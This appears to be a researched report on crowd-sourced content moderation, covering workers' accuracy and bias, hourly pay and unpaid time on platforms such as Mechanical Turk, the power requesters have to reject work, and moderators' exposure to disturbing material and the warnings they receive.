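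| Feedback | Approval or rejection, and perhaps a score on test questions | An accuracy target and a supervisor |
| Updates | A new task page | Frequent changes of policy during the job |

Crowd workers try to make good use of the instructions they get. In interviews by Hettiachchi and colleagues, one worker took notes on the instructions, and another said she would normally message the requester if the instructions were unclear. Several followed a requester's definition of hate speech even when they disagreed with it. One explained that without a definition, he would use his own. Many requesters give workers little guidance. On the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, about 200 kinds of task prominently displayed an example, and about 3,500 didn't.

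Crowd workers mostly can't compare answers with each other and discuss their differences. Such discussion can greatly improve agreement, even between experts. The two researchers who decided which tweets were political for Thebault-Spieker's experiment agreed on about 76% of the first set. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on about 91% of the next.

Careful labelling projects build in such discussion. Annotators for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI systems apply moderation rules, first labelled the same difficult cases independently. They then discussed their disagreements with an adjudicator, who used them to sharpen the definitions. For *PAM* (2025), a project on moderation filters, researchers hired nine experienced annotators through a contracting firm and paid them by the hour. The annotators received the full policies, practised on 20 examples and could ask questions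 over a messaging channel throughout. They spent about five minutes on each item, compared with about 14 seconds for the workers who judged misogynistic tweets, although the items were different.

A buyer with a small batch could copy this, but 20 practice examples at five minutes each take an hour and forty minutes, which is longer than most workers would spend on the batch itself. Splitting a confusing question in two, as Hakimi and colleagues did, is cheaper because the buyer pays for it once and every worker benefits.

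### Mistakes under employment

A job with a vendor doesn't guarantee careful decisions either. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India about how they decide. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators typically had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each. The crowd workers in the misogyny experiment took nearly as long over a single tweet. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Pam, 2025), a post that excerpts the researchers' own article, adds that moderators received vague training and had to be at least 95% accurate under constantly changing policies.

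The moderators coped by choosing whatever took the least time. Chatterjee watched through screen sharing as they handled quick items first and put off complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and reducing its reach took four, so moderators were more likely to remove posts whose reach they could have reduced instead. They also relied on tools that removed flagged words automatically. As a result, some harmful posts stayed online and some harmless ones came down.

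Other employed moderators may have even less time. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a report on working conditions, reports 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases a shift in Colombia and Kenya. At that speed, the cases would fill less than half of an eight-hour shift, so the 7 to 12 seconds may be the time limit for a decision rather than the overall pace of work.

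Interviews can show how a target leads to mistakes, but not how often. None of these studies compared the error rates of vendor-employed moderators and crowd workers on the same posts. Still, a company that replaced its crowd workers with employees and gave each of them 1,500 items a day might gain very little accuracy.

### Does the size of the batch matter in itself?

The four experiments that compared crowd workers with experts used very different amounts of work.

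| Experiment | Workers | Amount each judged | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thebault-Spieker and colleagues | 468 | 10 tweets | 69% to 84% for individuals, depending on the kind of tweet |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | 109 | 30 tweets | 64%, then 59%, for individuals |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | 5 | 498 discussion threads | Kappa of 0.58 for the majority |
| Hakimi and colleagues | 6 | About 1,360 comments, if shared equally | 88% for the majority |

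The workers who judged the most did well, but longer engagements may not be the reason, because the experiments also differed in language, subject, screening and wording, and the last two results are for pooled answers. Within each experiment, everybody had roughly the same amount of work. None of the four experiments can therefore isolate the effect of batch size or length of engagement on moderation, and neither can the marketplace data. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues copied small-batch hiring but had no group with a larger batch for comparison. They also did not ask workers about past moderation experience, which they acknowledge could have affected the results.

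To test directly whether batch size affects accuracy, researchers could randomly assign workers to batches of different sizes, for example 20 or 2,000 posts, with the same rules, pay and screening. If workers in the large batch did better from their first 20 posts, the promise of more work would be attracting better workers or making them try harder. If they improved only later, practice would be the reason. However, *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025), a review of 250 papers from a leading crowdsourcing conference, found that from 2018 the conference's topics gradually shifted from the quality of crowd work towards how people and AI systems work together.

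### Fairness to authors and readers

Moderation can be unfair to people who post, when a platform removes one group's harmless posts more often, and to readers, when it leaves up more of what one group finds abusive. There is more evidence on unfairness to readers. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the verdicts of 16,221 American Mechanical Turk workers on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30% when they judged the same comments. The figure was 35% for Black workers and 39% for Asian workers, both higher than for white workers.

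These seemingly modest differences can have a large combined effect. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators, with one member deciding each comment, and calculated how much moderation would reduce the toxicity each demographic group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Even when a team matched the American population, the reduction was smallest for Black workers and those who were lesbian, gay or bisexual.

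Even when a majority of five decided, Black workers remained less protected than white workers until Black people made up about 60% of the team. The exact threshold is uncertain because Chen and Lee simulated the votes by estimating how workers would have judged comments they never saw. The workers were also giving their own opinions instead of applying a platform's rules, and the dataset deliberately included many disputed comments. A clear rule would probably narrow the gaps on a real service, although the misogyny experiment suggests it might not. Left-leaning workers there matched the experts 70% of the time and right-leaning workers 63%. With fuller definitions, the gap widened to 69% and 54%. Since "accuracy" in that experiment meant agreeing with three researchers, it may partly measure how much a worker thinks like them.

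Chen and Lee cite research by Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged people's accounts of their own experiences of racism. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a related finding by Sap and colleagues (2022) that conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on racist beliefs, tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher on posts written in African American English. A crowd made up mostly of such annotators would remove Black users' harmless posts and leave up abuse aimed at them.

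A worker's background sometimes matters less than a buyer might expect. Men and women were about equally accurate on the misogynistic tweets, and Hettiachchi and colleagues note that Goyal and colleagues (2022) also found no significant difference between men and women who labelled hate speech directed at women. They also cite a study of crowd workers in 50 countries, whose ratings of hatefulness differed more between individuals than between countries. A buyer who filters workers by gender or country may end up with a crowd that disagrees almost as much as before.

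The kind of post can matter more than the worker's politics. In Thebault-Spieker's experiment, workers using the simple question correctly judged 83% of tweets from accounts aimed at conservatives and 69% of those from accounts aimed at liberals. When workers used Twitter's policy instead, the gap narrowed from 14 points to 11. A worker's party did not significantly affect whether an individual answer was correct.

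Thebault-Spieker and colleagues also report that politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of labeling a tweet correctly when one worker's vote was enough to label it political. A team using that rule should catch at least as many political tweets as its members do on average, yet the reported share fell from more than two-thirds for individuals to around 40% for teams. Without an explanation for the drop, the result is a reason to test mixed teams again, but not yet a good argument for hiring varied crowds.

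### What a mistake does

When a worker wrongly flags a post, the author may lose the post, though they can perhaps appeal. The mistake can also affect other people. Chen and Lee report that Lee and colleagues found that Black users felt a weaker sense of belonging after they saw a platform suppress posts about racism.

When a worker misses a hateful post, it stays up, and the person it targets has to live with it or report it again. The platform is less likely to find out about this mistake than about a wrongful removal, because the author of a removed post has a reason to complain, while many people who see an abusive post will leave. A company that judges its moderation by successful appeals will therefore notice its wrongful removals but underestimate how much abuse it misses.

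Suppose a queue holds 1,000 reported tweets, 200 of them hateful, and one worker decides each. At error rates like those in the first round of the misogyny experiment, the workers would leave up about 100 hateful tweets and remove about 220 harmless ones. Taking the majority decision of three workers would reduce the wrongful removals but would still miss about half the hateful tweets, because each worker has only about an even chance of catching one.

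If a worker's wrong answer becomes a training label, its effect depends on whether other workers make the same mistake. A classifier can partly average out scattered errors, but it will learn a consistent one, such as treating a dialect as abusive. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research by Kocoń and colleagues (2021) in which automated systems recognised hate speech better where annotators agreed more, but agreement helps only if the annotators are right. A shared mistake is also hard to detect if the company tests the classifier on labels from the same crowd, because the test will count the repeated error as correct.

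## Pay, unpaid time and rejected work

Crowd platforms pay by the image or post, so a worker's hourly earnings depend on how fast she works, how much of her time is unpaid, and how much of her work the requester accepts.

Suppose a batch contains 20 images at three cents each, and a worker judges them all in four minutes. She earns 60 cents, or $9 an hour for the time spent judging, which is above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. But she also spent three minutes finding the batch and reading its rules, so she actually earns $5.14 an hour. If the requester then rejects her work on one image in ten, she gets 54 cents, or $4.63 an hour.

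The general formula for her hourly pay is

60 × n × r × (1 − q) / (n × t + u)

where *n* is the number of images, *r* the price of each, *q* the share that the requester rejects, *t* the minutes she needs per image and *u* the unpaid minutes that come with the batch. Those unpaid minutes are much the same for ten images as for a thousand, so they matter most when the batch is small.

| Images in the batch | Minutes of judging | Unpaid share of her time | Hourly pay |
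|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 60% | $3.24 |
| 20 | 4 | 43% | $4.63 |
| 100 | 20 | 13% | $7.04 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1% | $7.98 |

The requester with ten images would have to offer more than seven cents per image to match the hourly pay of the largest batch. Few workers can escape the problem by picking well-paid tasks, because a very short task pays little even at a good hourly rate. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-minute survey that pays at a rate of £18 an hour. The worker gets 30 pence and would have to find 2,250 such surveys to fill a working week.

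### Earnings on Mechanical Turk

The most detailed measurements date from the 2010s. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plug-in that recorded when workers accepted and submitted each task. Between September 2014 and January 2017, it logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, all of whom had chosen to install it. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. Workers often accept several tasks at once to reserve them, so timing each task separately can count the same minute twice. Correcting for this raised the median to $2.11, and counting the short gaps between tasks as working time then lowered it to $1.99.

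Most of the unpaid time that the plug-in recorded went on tasks that workers started and then returned, perhaps because the instructions made no sense or the page was broken. These were 13% of the tasks but took 32% of the hours. The 32% is probably an overestimate. Half of the returned tasks took less than half a minute, while the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones account for most of the time, and some of those workers may have left the computer. Hara and colleagues removed extreme times for submitted tasks but describe no such step for returned ones.

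Pay was very low even if most of the time recorded on returned tasks is an error. Workers earned an average of $95.96 over an average of 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour. If every returned task had taken only the median time, they would have earned about $2.50 an hour. Dividing the averages this way gives more weight to the people who worked the most, so the low median wage cannot be explained only by people who tried the site for an afternoon.

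The average requester, however, paid $11.58 an hour. The two figures are compatible because that average counts a requester who posted one task the same as one who posted more than 400,000, and those who posted the most tended to pay badly.

Hara and colleagues reported pay for two categories of task that come close to moderation, though not for moderation itself. The roughly 410,000 tasks open only to workers with a qualification for adult content paid a median of $4.25 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks that required no qualification. Checking tasks, such as verifying an image or detecting spam, paid a median of $3.60 an hour. Moderation may therefore have been among the better-paid microtasks, though these rates exclude the time between tasks.

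Berg and colleagues analysed a more international survey for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency. It reached 3,500 workers in 75 countries on five platforms, in two rounds in 2015 and 2017. The pay figures that people usually quote come from the second round, in which about 2,000 workers reported their typical weekly earnings and hours. They averaged $4.43 per hour of paid work. Including unpaid time spent looking for tasks, taking qualification tests and doing work that earned nothing, they averaged $3.31 an hour, and half made less than $2.16. Workers put in about 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. Average pay, again including unpaid time, ranged from $1.33 an hour in Africa to $4.70 in North America.

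*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) also used a browser plug-in on Mechanical Turk, but focused on unpaid work, or "invisible labour", which includes searching for good tasks, writing to requesters and managing payments. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), counting this time reduced the median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) reports that the same study found nearly a third of workers' time was unpaid. The fall in pay fits better if unpaid time was equal to a third of paid time, rather than a third of all time. That would also match the ILO's figure of 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour.

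### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Evidence | Median hourly pay on Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | Browser logs, 2014–2017 | $1.77 to $2.11 |
| Pew Research Center | Survey, February 2016 | About $5 |
| Berg and colleagues | Survey, 2017 | $5.63 in the United States, $1.67 in India |
| Toxtli and colleagues | Browser plug-in, published 2021 | $2.83 |

Country explains part of the spread. Berg and colleagues separate American workers from Indian ones, whereas Hara's figure pools everybody who installed the plug-in.

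The studies also reached different people. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, posted its questionnaire as a paid task and got answers from 3,370 workers who were active that month and chose to take part. Such a task mostly reaches people who use the site a lot. The Americans in the ILO survey averaged almost 33 hours a week on Mechanical Turk, while the median worker in Hara's logs had about six hours of recorded work in total. Regulars know which requesters pay properly, so they very likely earn more.

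Errors in memory don't explain why the surveys produced higher hourly pay figures than the logs. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites research in which workers overestimated their task time by 38%, which would lower their estimates of hourly pay. Self-reports of time spent searching for tasks seem especially unreliable. In the ILO survey, workers on Prolific, the research-participant site, reported 14 unpaid minutes per paid hour. In a separate survey by the German union IG Metall, which Berg and colleagues also cite, most Prolific workers said they spent more than an hour looking for tasks for every hour they worked.

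A better design would compare what workers remember earning with what the platform paid them. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026) does this on Prolific by checking workers' reported earnings against validated ones. Its survey also has separate questions about time on tasks and time spent searching or waiting.

### Newer figures

Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed workers on the crowd platforms Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024 and received 639 complete responses. The average worker made $1.22 an hour and about $59 a month, compared with Egypt's minimum wage of nearly $150 a month. Many had also worked on Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System, where Kala had checked phrases for adult content a decade earlier. One worker said Clickworker held the money from that platform for 39 days before it reached PayPal,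 and the worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to withdraw it.

Raymond and colleagues' figure for Egypt, $1.22 an hour, is close to the ILO's African average of $1.33 with unpaid time included, so the hourly rate in dollars has probably changed little since 2017. Their own comparison, which makes Egyptian pay look like a quarter of the going rate, uses the ILO's $4.43, an average for all countries that leaves out unpaid time.

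Data workers in the United States earn far more, but many also wait without pay. The communications union CWA found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week among those it surveyed. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For a worker with median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce actual pay to less than $12 an hour. These workers have many more paid hours than most people who do microtasks, so the $15 median shouldn't be taken as typical pay for crowd work.

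Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, found that people who use online platforms for a side income report a disproportionate amount of unpaid time, even though they work fewer paid hours. One would expect this pattern when work comes in small batches, although the survey covers much more than microtasks. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on their labour standards, found that only four of the 16 large online platforms it examined ensured a minimum wage, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025).

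### Who can reject an answer, and what it costs

On Mechanical Turk, the requester alone decided whether to pay. Amazon's terms required requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", but did not define the phrase, and Amazon refused to settle disputes. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, explain that a requester who rejected work had to fill in the box for reasons, but could enter just "X" or a full stop. The requester could also keep and use the rejected answer. In October 2017 Amazon added a rule against rejecting work "without good cause", though Berg and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would enforce it.

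A requester's software could compare workers' answers and approve or reject them automatically, so often no person looked at them. One large requester told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. If a manager earns $30 an hour, a minute spent on a dispute costs the company 50 cents, compared with three cents for the image in question.

A rejected image loses a worker three cents in pay, but the greater harm is to her approval rate. Suppose she has submitted 1,000 images and requesters have approved every one. A requester with a faulty answer key then rejects her whole batch of 20. She loses 60 cents, and her approval rate falls to 98%, so she can no longer work for requesters who demand 99%. To get back to 99%, she needs another 980 approvals in a row. At twelve seconds an image, that takes more than three hours, and she has to find the work among requesters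 who accept a lower rate.

Rejection rates varied widely between platforms. In the ILO survey, experienced workers on Mechanical Turk reported that requesters had rejected about 1% of their work, compared with 10% on Microworkers, 14% on CrowdFlower and 15% on Clickworker. The one-in-ten rate in the example above would have been ordinary on some sites but very high on Mechanical Turk. The rate on Mechanical Turk was similarly low in Hara's logs, where requesters had rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in captured (about 30% of all tasks).

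Rejection can influence what workers do even when it is rare. Hara and colleagues suggest that some workers returned tasks because they feared a rejection more than losing the time they had put in. If so, part of the harm from rejection appears in the data as returned work.

Only 12% of workers in the ILO survey thought all their rejections were justified, while about half thought only some were. Workers aren't neutral judges of their own mistakes, but when a requester gives "X" as the reason for a rejection, there is no way to tell who is right.

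### Learning to answer like everyone else

Silberman and Irani describe how a requester's software can call in a third worker when the first two disagree, then pay the two whose answers match and reject the other's work. The majority vote then decides both the item and who gets paid, and using it to decide pay can make it less reliable for deciding the item.

Suppose a worker recognises a reclaimed slur as harmless but thinks there's a 70% chance that any other worker will flag the post. With three workers and three cents for each answer that matches the majority, her prospects are these:

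| Her answer | Chance that both others disagree with her | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless", which she believes | 49% | 1.5 cents |
| "Hateful", which she expects from others | 9% | 2.7 cents |

Answering honestly costs the worker more than 40% of her expected pay and puts her approval rate at risk. If she had no idea how the others would answer, her own reading would be her best guess at theirs, and she would have no reason to hide it. The scheme therefore does little damage on obvious pictures. It mainly discourages honest answers from workers who know they understand a post better than the others do, and a moderation buyer would learn the most from those answers.

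Requesters can cheaply avoid denying workers pay for disagreeing with the majority. They can pay everyone who passes a few clear test questions and use the majority's answer only to decide what to do with the post.

In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) documented how the fear of rejection affected workers more generally. They asked American workers to comment on Mechanical Turk's terms, and 437 of the 1,092 comments were about rejection. Some described obvious errors by requesters. One person lost payment for skipping the translation part of a survey that didn't have one. Other workers said they protected themselves by avoiding requesters who were new to the site and preferring short tasks with clear standards. When an answer had a minimum length, one worker used a character counter to exceed it by 50 characters.

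The comments came from people who wanted to discuss the terms, so they don't show how common these habits were. They do suggest that cautious workers have reasons to skip a job like judging a few hundred posts for hate speech, because the buyer is often new, the rules are long and the right answer is debatable.

### Blocked accounts and Turkopticon

A requester on Mechanical Turk could also block a worker, and enough blocks could lead Amazon to suspend the worker's account. In an interview for the ILO, one worker said that people on the forums put the limit at about three blocks in six months, but nobody knew for sure, and Amazon didn't always tell workers when they had been blocked. Some requesters used the block button to stop a person from taking the same survey twice, without realising that it counted against the worker. Microworkers, by contrast, published its rule that anyone whose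 success rate fell below 75% could take no jobs for 30 days.

As a partial remedy, Silberman and Irani built Turkopticon in 2008. Workers use this website and browser extension to rate requesters for pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication, so that other workers can see the scores before they accept a task. By January 2016, workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. Silberman and Irani cite a 2014 experiment by economists, which found that requesters with good ratings paid about 40% more per hour of work than those with neutral or bad ones. Well-rated requesters also attracted workers almost twice as fast, which gave other requesters some reason to treat workers better.

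McInnis and colleagues experienced this as requesters when a bug in their task led 36 workers to email them within minutes, and their Turkopticon ratings fell sharply. They stopped the task and answered everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before.

But Turkopticon relied on unpaid work too. About 1,000 people a month wrote reviews, and no requester paid for the time it took to check them. Requesters could escape a bad score by opening a new account, while workers could have only one. In the ILO survey, 58% of crowd workers didn't know of any online forum or group where they could get advice. Silberman and Irani write that disputes over how to review "properly" sometimes turned vicious, and that their attempts to moderate them generally made things more complicated. Now that Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk, reviews of its requesters are of little use unless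 the same buyers use the same names on other platforms.

The lack of an appeal has persisted beyond Mechanical Turk. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German government's development agency, examines how companies use software to manage data workers and content moderators in Africa and Asia. It lists problems including unpaid qualification tasks that lead only to low-paid work, long waits between projects, and accounts that companies close without a clear reason or any appeal. Some workers receive gift cards or cryptocurrency and lose part of their pay converting it into money they can spend. Companies may also watch workers through their webcams, sometimes in their homes.

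The report draws on more than 35 expert interviews, three consultations and earlier research, so it is better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are. It also covers moderators who work for vendors, some of whom cannot skip an item even if it is disturbing. A crowd worker can usually return a task and lose only the time spent on it. Protesting can be riskier for crowd workers than returning a task. One of the Egyptian workers told Raymond and colleagues that people had complained together about a cut in rates and "took a ban".

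### The case for choosing your own hours

Many crowd workers value the work for reasons other than pay. They can work for ten minutes while a child sleeps and stop without asking anyone, whereas an ordinary job would require them to persuade an employer to hire them and then turn up at set times, usually away from home. In the ILO survey, 22% of workers in 2017 said they did crowd work mainly because they preferred to work from home. Another 8% said it was because they could only work from home, a reason given by 15% of women and 5% of men.

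Several of them explained why. One American was looking after a mother who would otherwise have gone into a nursing home. An Indian worker had a spinal cord injury, and depression and anxiety made it hard for a German worker to go out and meet people. The pay can also be good by local standards for people far from well-paid jobs. A Venezuelan worker's parents, an engineer and a teacher, together made "around 85 a month". After adjusting for prices, Berg and colleagues found that the average Indian worker on Mechanical Turk in 2017 earned 1.3 times as much as the average American. Only 7% of workers across the platforms said they were dissatisfied.

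Defenders of crowd work conclude that regulators should be wary of making it more like a job. If a platform had to offer shifts and vet every worker, it might exclude people who can't find or keep an ordinary job, and those people would be worse off than they are now, earning three cents an image.

Crowd workers can log in whenever they like, but they can only work when tasks are available. When the ILO asked why they weren't doing more crowd work, 58% said there wasn't enough of it. About 43% worked at night and 36% regularly worked seven days a week, partly because of other commitments and partly because good tasks went to whoever saw them first. One Clickworker user felt "in control of the work" but couldn't control when it was available.

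Some people who accept the pay have no better option. One in five workers lived in a household whose income didn't cover basic needs, and in Africa the figure was 42%. In Egypt, 83% of the workers whom Raymond and colleagues surveyed named financial necessity as their main motive. A carer who takes the only paid work she can do from home prefers it to no income, but her choice doesn't show that the pay is fair or that she wouldn't want more. *In Crowd Veritas* asked workers what hourly rate they would accept for studies that ran over a longer period, and the answers on Mechanical Turk averaged about $13. The low rate of dissatisfaction is also weak evidence, because people who dislike crowd work tend to give it up and are then unlikely to answer a survey on a crowd platform.

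A minority of workers can do most of the work on these sites even if, as defenders can argue, most people there only want some extra money. Pew Research Center found that Mechanical Turk was the primary source of income for 25% of its workers, and the ILO found a similar share, 32%, across its five platforms. If ten people in a hundred work 40 hours a week and the other ninety work two, the ten do more than two-thirds of the hours. Work in real markets is divided rather like this. In Hara's logs, half of the workers did fewer than 130 tasks, while one did more than 107,000. A typical answer is therefore likely to come from somebody who depends on the site much more than the typical worker, who may be a student earning pocket money.

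Flexible hours also don't require most of the practices that workers complain about. Workers could still choose when to log in if requesters paid for the three minutes it took to read the rules, or gave a real reason for rejecting an image. It is less clear whether requesters would post as much work if it cost them more. Prolific asked researchers to pay at least $6.50 an hour, and its workers had the second-highest earnings in the ILO survey, after Americans on Mechanical Turk. But they averaged only four and a half hours a week on the site, and several complained that there were too few studies. The shortage may have had little to do with the price, because Prolific limited how many tasks each person could see, but workers who need the money will care about their weekly total as well as their hourly rate.

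## Exposure to disturbing material without an employer

A crowd worker may not find out that a task contains violence or abuse until the picture loads, whereas a moderator employed by a vendor knows when she takes the job that she will see such material. The crowd worker Kristy Milland once opened a task and found a slide show of stills from videos by the terrorist group ISIS. The instructions looked like those for any other photo-tagging job, according to a press account that EU-OSHA quotes.

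A moderator at an outsourcing company usually has a manager and colleagues, and sometimes a psychologist. EU-OSHA interviewed a man who had reviewed content both through platforms and for a traditional company. The company had trained counsellors and a health and safety policy. He knew of no real guidance from the platforms, except that one suggested taking breaks. This is one worker's account, but EU-OSHA also found hardly any examples in the wider literature of platforms taking protective measures. A group of technology companies had written a handbook for employees who deal with images of child abuse, but it did not seem to have reached platform workers.

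Screening is also minimal. Mechanical Turk let requesters restrict a task to workers who held its adult-content qualification, which showed that a worker was old enough to see such material but not whether she had recently been assaulted. Requesters often don't know a worker's exact age either, which may matter because some researchers suspect that moderators under 25 are more vulnerable to stress-related disorders.

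### Ten batches from ten requesters

Suppose ten requesters each post a batch of 50 images and, to be careful, include no more than ten violent ones. A worker who takes all ten batches in one evening, at 12 seconds per image, judges 500 images in an hour and forty minutes and may see 100 violent ones. Every requester has kept to its limit, and none knows about the other nine.

If a moderator reviews 100 disturbing images, an employer with a single queue could count them and move her to spam for the rest of the shift. If she reviews the same images as a crowd worker in ten separate tasks, the platform has a record of the tasks she accepted, but not of what the images showed unless requesters label their tasks or share the answers. If she found five of those tasks on another site, neither platform has the full list.

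Accurate warnings don't solve this problem. If one image in 100 is violent, a worker who judges one batch of 50 has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Over ten such batches, the chance is more than 99%, and she should expect to see about five violent images. She would have to keep count herself, and would probably have to look at the images to do it.

### Harm among employed moderators

Most measurements of psychological harm come from people who moderate as a regular job. Spence and colleagues surveyed 167 moderators online for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), and 53% reported distress at a clinical level. Those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. Spence and DeMarco surveyed another 160 moderators, all at one international company, for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). Just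 over a quarter had moderate to severe distress and a third had low wellbeing, according to Middlesex University, where both researchers work.

These surveys used short questionnaires about general distress, which cannot identify a particular illness. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave standard clinical questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 49% above that for depression. On average, the moderators spent three hours a day on potentially distressing content and had 13 unwanted memories of it in two weeks. Half said they worked for neither a large technology company nor a vendor, so it isn't clear who employed them.

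The same team also studied 19 moderators around Seattle and compared them with 26 people who labelled harmless data or did technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The questionnaire percentages are therefore better read as the share of moderators with many symptoms than as the share with the disorder.

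In the interviews, moderators were still about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. Gauthier and colleagues also report a very large gap in the severity of PTSD symptoms, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewers rated those symptoms only in people who had experienced an event that counts as trauma. All 19 moderators qualified through their work, but apparently only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did, so the other 25 would have scored zero whatever their symptoms. Hazardous drinking was less common among the moderators (11% against 38%).

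Researchers disagree about how much the amount of exposure matters. In the international sample, hours of distressing content per day did not predict the severity of PTSD or depression once Gauthier and colleagues accounted for other features of the work. But one of those features was how much a moderator's unwanted memories upset her. Exposure presumably causes such memories, so controlling for that distress could hide part of the effect of exposure.

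In the same analysis, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms, and those who rated their workplace's support for wellbeing poorly were more depressed. Isolation might be harmful, which would be a concern for crowd workers, but people who are already depressed might also talk less and think worse of their workplace.

### How far the findings carry over

These percentages don't apply directly to crowd workers, many of whom see much less disturbing material. The median worker in Hara and colleagues' logs had about six hours of recorded work, on tasks of every kind. The international moderators would have spent that long on distressing content in two days. But a crowd worker who works long hours and specialises in adult-content tasks could have as much exposure as an employee.

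EU-OSHA concludes that moderation is riskiest when people do it as microtasks, because poor support and insecure income add to the strain of the content. It cites a survey of ten types of platform work, in which online microwork was the most stressful and had the highest share of workers who said it endangered their health or safety. That survey covered microtasks in general, so it supports the claim about working conditions better than the claim about moderation.

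A crowd worker can also quit a task, but how much pay she loses depends on how the requester divides the work. Suppose a page of 40 images pays $1.20 and the thirty-first shows torture. If she quits there, she gets nothing for the first 30 images, which is 90 cents' worth of work. If the requester had posted the same images as 40 tasks at three cents each, she could return that one and still be owed the 90 cents, provided the requester didn't reject her earlier answers. Paying by the image doesn't raise the requester's wage bill, and it makes stopping much easier for the worker.

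### Warnings that might put workers off

Requesters decide what a worker learns about a task before she accepts it. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed crowd tasks with disturbing content, 16 from industry and seven from universities. The tasks included labelling hate speech, judging what content to remove and prompting AI systems to produce harmful answers. Most had used Prolific or Mechanical Turk. The interviewers asked the designers to walk through a task they had built.

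The designers had no common standard for warning workers. Some thought an honest description of the task was enough. One put "toxicity" among the keywords, and another mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. Others named the content or the reactions it might cause, such as fear and depression. The designers also differed on how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that anybody who used the internet regularly had already seen similar material, while another went through the content with colleagues to agree on a limit.

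Feedback corrected some of these guesses. One designer was shocked when a worker wrote that a task had given him PTSD. Another had stopped asking for comments, believing that workers would exaggerate. On one platform the feedback form appeared only at the end of the task, so a designer who relied on it would not hear from workers who quit because the material was unbearable.

In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) tried to design better warnings with the people who would use them. They met separately for an hour with each of 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three employees of crowd platforms, partly so that workers could speak freely. Participants described tasks they knew and their ideal warning, then criticised mock-ups. These varied in how specific the warning was, how much control workers had over which tasks they saw, and how much help designers got with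 writing the warning.

Workers generally wanted to know what the images would contain and wanted platforms to respect their choices. One said that if a worker opts out of sensitive content, "it shouldn't be popping up anymore". A platform employee was more cautious about what an opt-in question achieves, saying it "gives the company or the employer some cover". The word "sensitive" was also ambiguous. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, and another thought of Netflix's nudity and violence warnings.

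Designers in both studies worried that clear warnings and filters would leave them with too few workers. One expected most workers to filter out sensitive tasks. Some workers also disliked filters, because they would see fewer tasks, and preferred to decide on each task from a good description.

Neither study measured how many workers decline a task because of a clear warning. A requester could find out by posting half of a batch with a vague warning and half with a specific one. Suppose 60% of the workers who would accept the vague version decline the specific one. If workers arrive at a steady rate, the clearly labelled half takes two and a half times as long to fill. That delay is a real problem for a site with a photograph to review, but the vague version fills faster only because it recruits people who would have declined if the warning had been specific. The requester could instead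 offer more money or wait.

Some designers were also vague because they thought a warning might influence the answers. This concern is reasonable in an experiment on people's spontaneous reactions, but much weaker in moderation, where the worker is supposed to apply a rule. One designer had also noticed shorter and vaguer answers after failing to warn people properly. A warning could still change who does the work. If people who have been targets of racist abuse avoid a batch of racist posts, the buyer loses some of the workers most likely to recognise a coded insult.

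Even a good warning can't cover everything, so workers also wanted to be able to stop partway through a task. One said of a task that became more and more distressing, "I had no option than to complete it." A designer in the interview study told workers that they could leave at any time without hurting their standing, but those who left got no pay. Several workers in the design sessions asked for partial payment, and at least one designer thought this was fair because the unfinished answers would still be useful.

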